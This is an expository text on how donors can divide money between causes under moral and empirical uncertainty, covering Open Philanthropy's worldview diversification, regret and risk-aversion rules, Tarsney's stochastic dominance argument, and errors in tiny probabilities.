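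Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation of the policy began with the case against it. Malaria nets cost about \$100 for each year of life saved, while campaigns to free hens from cages cost about one cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life. Someone who values the two years equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters should think them worthless. Open Philanthropy accepted that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right favours concentrating on it. With square-root returns, $a$ would be about 100 and the best share for that worldview about 99.99%.

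It replied that it regarded several of the worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value", because each might turn out to be the best after more careful thought. It also guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget produces $X$ in an ordinary one. Spreading the money evenly produces $5X+9X=14X$, while giving it all to the best produces only $2\times5X=10X$.

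An uneven split would do better, however. If the same rate of diminishing returns holds at every level of spending, the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the budget, which raises the total to about $15.7X$. If one worldview were more than nine times as good as the rest, concentrating on it would be better than an even spread. Open Philanthropy said that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

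It argued that unknown mistakes strengthen the case for spreading the budget. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth $1{,}000X$, and another is worth nothing. An even spread yields at least $1{,}008X$, while concentrating on the favourite yields an expected $208X$. The example favours spreading because it makes the ten worldviews almost equal in expectation. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1{,}000X$, so the favourite is worth $104X$ on average and each of the others $100.8X$. If only the speculative worldview could turn out to be a thousand times better than it looks, the same uncertainty would favour concentrating on it.

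The policy's other main defence is that some worldviews may have no common scale. In its 2018 account of how it planned to divide its funds, Open Philanthropy described two ways to compare chickens and humans under uncertainty. If the fixed unit is an improved human life, an improved chicken life is worth at least 1% of it on an animal-inclusive view and nothing on a human-centred view. A 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view then gives chickens at least 0.1% of a human's weight, enough to direct a great deal of money to them. If the fixed unit is an improved chicken life, an improved human life is worth at most 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centred view. A 10% credence in the human-centred view then has almost the same effect as certainty in it. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive, but had no principle for choosing it.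 Changing the scale in Dai's problem caused the same reversal.

Its solution was to divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own standards for choosing the best use of the money. It expected at least 50% to go to buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity, such as the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It also planned to spend at least \$50 million a year on policy and the same on scientific research, partly for practical reasons.

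Buckets let a funder take an opportunity that is exceptional by the standards of one worldview. In Open Philanthropy's example, cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human one, so a dollar does as much good as improving 5 human years. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million human years for \$1 million, making it about a thousand times better than the usual charities for humans. At 2 years per dollar, it would still rank below the campaigns on a single scale. With a human-centred bucket, the funder would pay for the treatment and give up only a small part of what a \$100 million budget could do for chickens.

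Open Philanthropy also imagined what people with different values might agree to before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would support everyone's favourite cause until returns fell sharply. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to share the winnings. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the winner gives up about half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, and the others gain far more by theirs. Like an internal parliament, the agreement needs no common scale, but applying it to one person's uncertainty means treating the views she is unsure about as if they were people with claims on her money.

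Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder generally allocates resources by how credible each worldview seems overall, without a precise formula. Coefficient Giving reports that in 2026 it was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity while also committing \$1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. It thinks worldview diversification suits funders of its size, and that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

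### Can caution justify the split?

If the worldviews have a common scale, splitting the budget further than diminishing returns require gives up expected value. Coefficient Giving concedes that it won't maximise impact by any single standard, and accepts this as a consequence of responding to deep uncertainty. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credences, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported doing so. Their own justification relies on bargaining, and two others rely on caution.

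One is to minimise the greatest possible regret, which is the gap between what the money achieves and the most it could have achieved. Suppose a dollar spent on the speculative cause does somewhere between 0 and $U$ units of good, and a dollar spent on the reliable cause between 0 and $V$. If the speculative cause gets a share $s$, the greatest regret is either $sV$, because that share was wasted, or $(1-s)U$, because the reliable cause was the one that failed. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so

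$$s=\frac{U}{U+V}.$$

This rule always splits the money, even with constant returns, and it ignores how likely each extreme is. But if the speculative cause's best case is 1,000 times better than the reliable cause's, the speculative cause gets 99.9% of the money. The donor also has to decide what each cause's best case is, and choosing a slightly more fanciful one for a cause shifts more money to it.

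The other justification is aversion to risk about the total good achieved. Suppose exactly one worldview is right and money spent on the others is wasted. If worldview $i$ has credence $q_i$, does $v_i$ units of good per dollar if right, and gets a share $s_i$, a donor who maximises the expected logarithm of the good she does maximises

$$\sum_i q_i\ln(v_is_i)=\sum_i q_i\ln s_i+\text{a constant}.$$

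The solution is $s_i=q_i$, so she divides her money in proportion to her credences, and the stakes don't affect the split, as in Nash bargaining. A donor who maximises the expected square root instead should make each share proportional to $q_i^2v_i$. If a worldview has a credence of 1% and 10,000 times as much at stake as its only rival, the first donor gives it 1% of the budget and the second gives it slightly more than half. Caution can therefore justify splitting by credence only with one particular curve, and the original problem was uncertainty about which curve to use.

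### Three kinds of risk aversion

In a 2023 series of reports, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined how the ranking of causes changes when donors do not simply maximise expected value. It distinguished three kinds of aversion: to bad states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, and to probabilities based on little evidence. Aversion to bad states favours preventing catastrophes and helping insects, since trillions of insects may be suffering. Donors averse to making no difference should lean towards helping people who already exist, and against helping animals that may feel nothing. Aversion to poorly supported probabilities counts against any project whose expected value varies widely between plausible estimates.

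These attitudes can conflict strongly. Suppose the world is worth 1 if it avoids a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A speculative project lowers the risk to 9.9%, and a reliable one adds 0.0005 to the world's value whatever happens. The speculative project has twice the expected value. A cautious donor could square probabilities, as in the version of Buchak's theory described earlier. If she applies this to the state of the world, the speculative project is worth $0.901^2-0.9^2\approx0.0018$, or 3.6 times as much as the reliable one. If she applies it to the difference her money makes, the speculative project has a 0.1% chance of preventing the catastrophe and is worth $0.001^2$, or one five-hundredth as much as the reliable one.

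Rethink Priorities also tested the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has far higher expected value than everything else. When it counted only the next few generations, this work was competitive with helping animals and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. Counting the distant future could make the value astronomical, but only under a few assumptions about how long the danger lasts and how the population grows.

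In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that applies this research. Its model estimates how much good each of eight charitable funds does in six future periods under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the funds under different worldviews, with explicit weights for humans and animals, and combines the results by up to nine methods, including Nash bargaining. The recommended split assumes a budget of \$200 million and allows for diminishing returns within each fund.

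A reader asked whether the results depend on giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away. A staff member of Rethink Priorities confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero produces very large scores for work on global catastrophes. The final split is less sensitive to this weight because it draws on 14 worldviews, some of which give the distant future no weight. Another reader objected that the lowest setting above zero in the accompanying quiz gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's capacity for welfare. He thought one could reasonably use the ratio of their neurons instead, about one in a million. Staff replied that the quiz is a simplification and that users can enter other weights in its advanced mode. Because shrimps are so numerous, a thousandfold difference in a very small weight could easily change which cause ranks first.

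### When background uncertainty settles the matter

A donor may be able to accept some long shots without deciding how cautious to be, if they stochastically dominate the safer options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Under almost any theory of choice, she should prefer the dominant option. A 2% chance of doing 100 units of good doesn't dominate a sure 1 unit, because it gives only a 2% chance of doing at least 1 unit.

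Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that this comparison leaves out the rest of the world. Anyone who cares about total value is very unsure how much of it exists regardless of what she does. He calls this background uncertainty, and proves that enough of it can make an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominant.

Let $B$ be the unknown background value and $x$ any level of the total. The sure unit lifts the total to $x$ only if $B$ is within 1 unit below it. The long shot does so only if it pays off, which has probability $p$, and $B$ is within $R$ units below $x$. The long shot therefore dominates if, for every $x$,

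$$p\,\Pr(x-R\le B<x)\ \ge\ \Pr(x-1\le B<x),$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $x$. If the donor's uncertainty is spread widely and smoothly, a range of 100 units is nearly 100 times as likely to contain $B$ as a range of 1 unit at its top. A chance slightly above 1% is then enough. But a probability can't exceed 1, so widening the range eventually stops helping.

For example, suppose the probability density of $B$ falls off exponentially on both sides of a central value, and $B$ lies 1,000 units from that value on average.

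| Prize | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% |

No prize makes a chance below about one in 1,000 dominant. The minimum chance is roughly the sure gain divided by the average distance of $B$ from its centre. If the reliable work saves 1,000 lives and the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world is equivalent to $10^{10}$ lives, the minimum is about one in ten million. A chance of one in 100,000 could then be high enough, but a chance of $10^{-30}$, which Tarsney mentions as an extreme case, could not.

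He concludes only that a donor may refuse the extreme bet, not that accepting it is irrational. This conclusion is weaker than rejecting fanaticism, but it fits the intuition that such bets are optional.

When the long shot dominates, every view on which more total value is better favours it, however curved the view's utility function, provided its expected utilities are defined. The donor then doesn't need to settle her credences or find a common scale. The log and square-root views can still disagree if she applies them only to the difference she makes, because that leaves out the background.

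The result also requires the background to be independent of whether her project pays off. Much of a donor's uncertainty fails this condition. For example, how much animals matter affects both the value already in the world and the value of her work for animals. If she is unsure how much they matter, she can't treat that uncertainty as background, and excluding it raises the minimum chance.

### Errors in a tiny probability

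Even a donor who maximises expected value has to estimate the chance of success, and for speculative work that estimate may rest on very little evidence. Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of saving $10^{16}$ lives and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing the loss of the same number. Its expected net gain is a billion lives. If the true chance of success is 20% lower than she thought, the expected result is a loss of a billion lives. For a project with an 80% chance of success and a 1% chance of equal harm, the same proportional error leaves the expected benefit large.

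*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous multifoliaterose, describes a dispute of this kind. In one person's model, a \$1 billion project reduces the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000, and extinction would eliminate $10^{25}$ years of healthy life, so the project would save $10^{11}$ years per dollar. The other person rejects the model. The first replies that the model must have at least a one in 100,000 chance of being right, which still leaves a million years per dollar, vastly better than malaria nets.

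That reply counts only the case in which the model is right, which contributes $10^{-5}\times10^{-5}=10^{-10}$ to the expected reduction in risk. If the project would on average *raise* the risk by more than about one in ten billion when the model is wrong, it does more harm than good. Publicity that provokes a dangerous reaction could easily raise the risk by that much, and nobody could measure the effect. The post's author also worried that similar arguments could support many conflicting projects, such as creating vast numbers of new universes in a laboratory or preventing anyone from doing so. The right choice between those two depends on whether the universes would contain more happiness than suffering.

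Being unsure about a probability doesn't always count against the long shot. A donor who thinks a long shot's chance of success is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-11}$ should use the average, about $5\times10^{-6}$, which only halves the expected value compared with using $10^{-5}$ alone.

But she also has to allow for how she found the project. If she searches many speculative projects for the most promising one, she will tend to pick one whose chance of success is overestimated. Suppose the true chances in a field cluster around $10^{-10}$, typically within a factor of ten, and estimates are also typically wrong by a factor of ten. If both spreads are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms follow a bell curve, she should expect a project with an estimated chance of one in a million to have a chance of only about $4\times10^{-8}$. With square-root returns, she should then give a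 little over 1% of her budget to a project that had seemed to warrant 90%.
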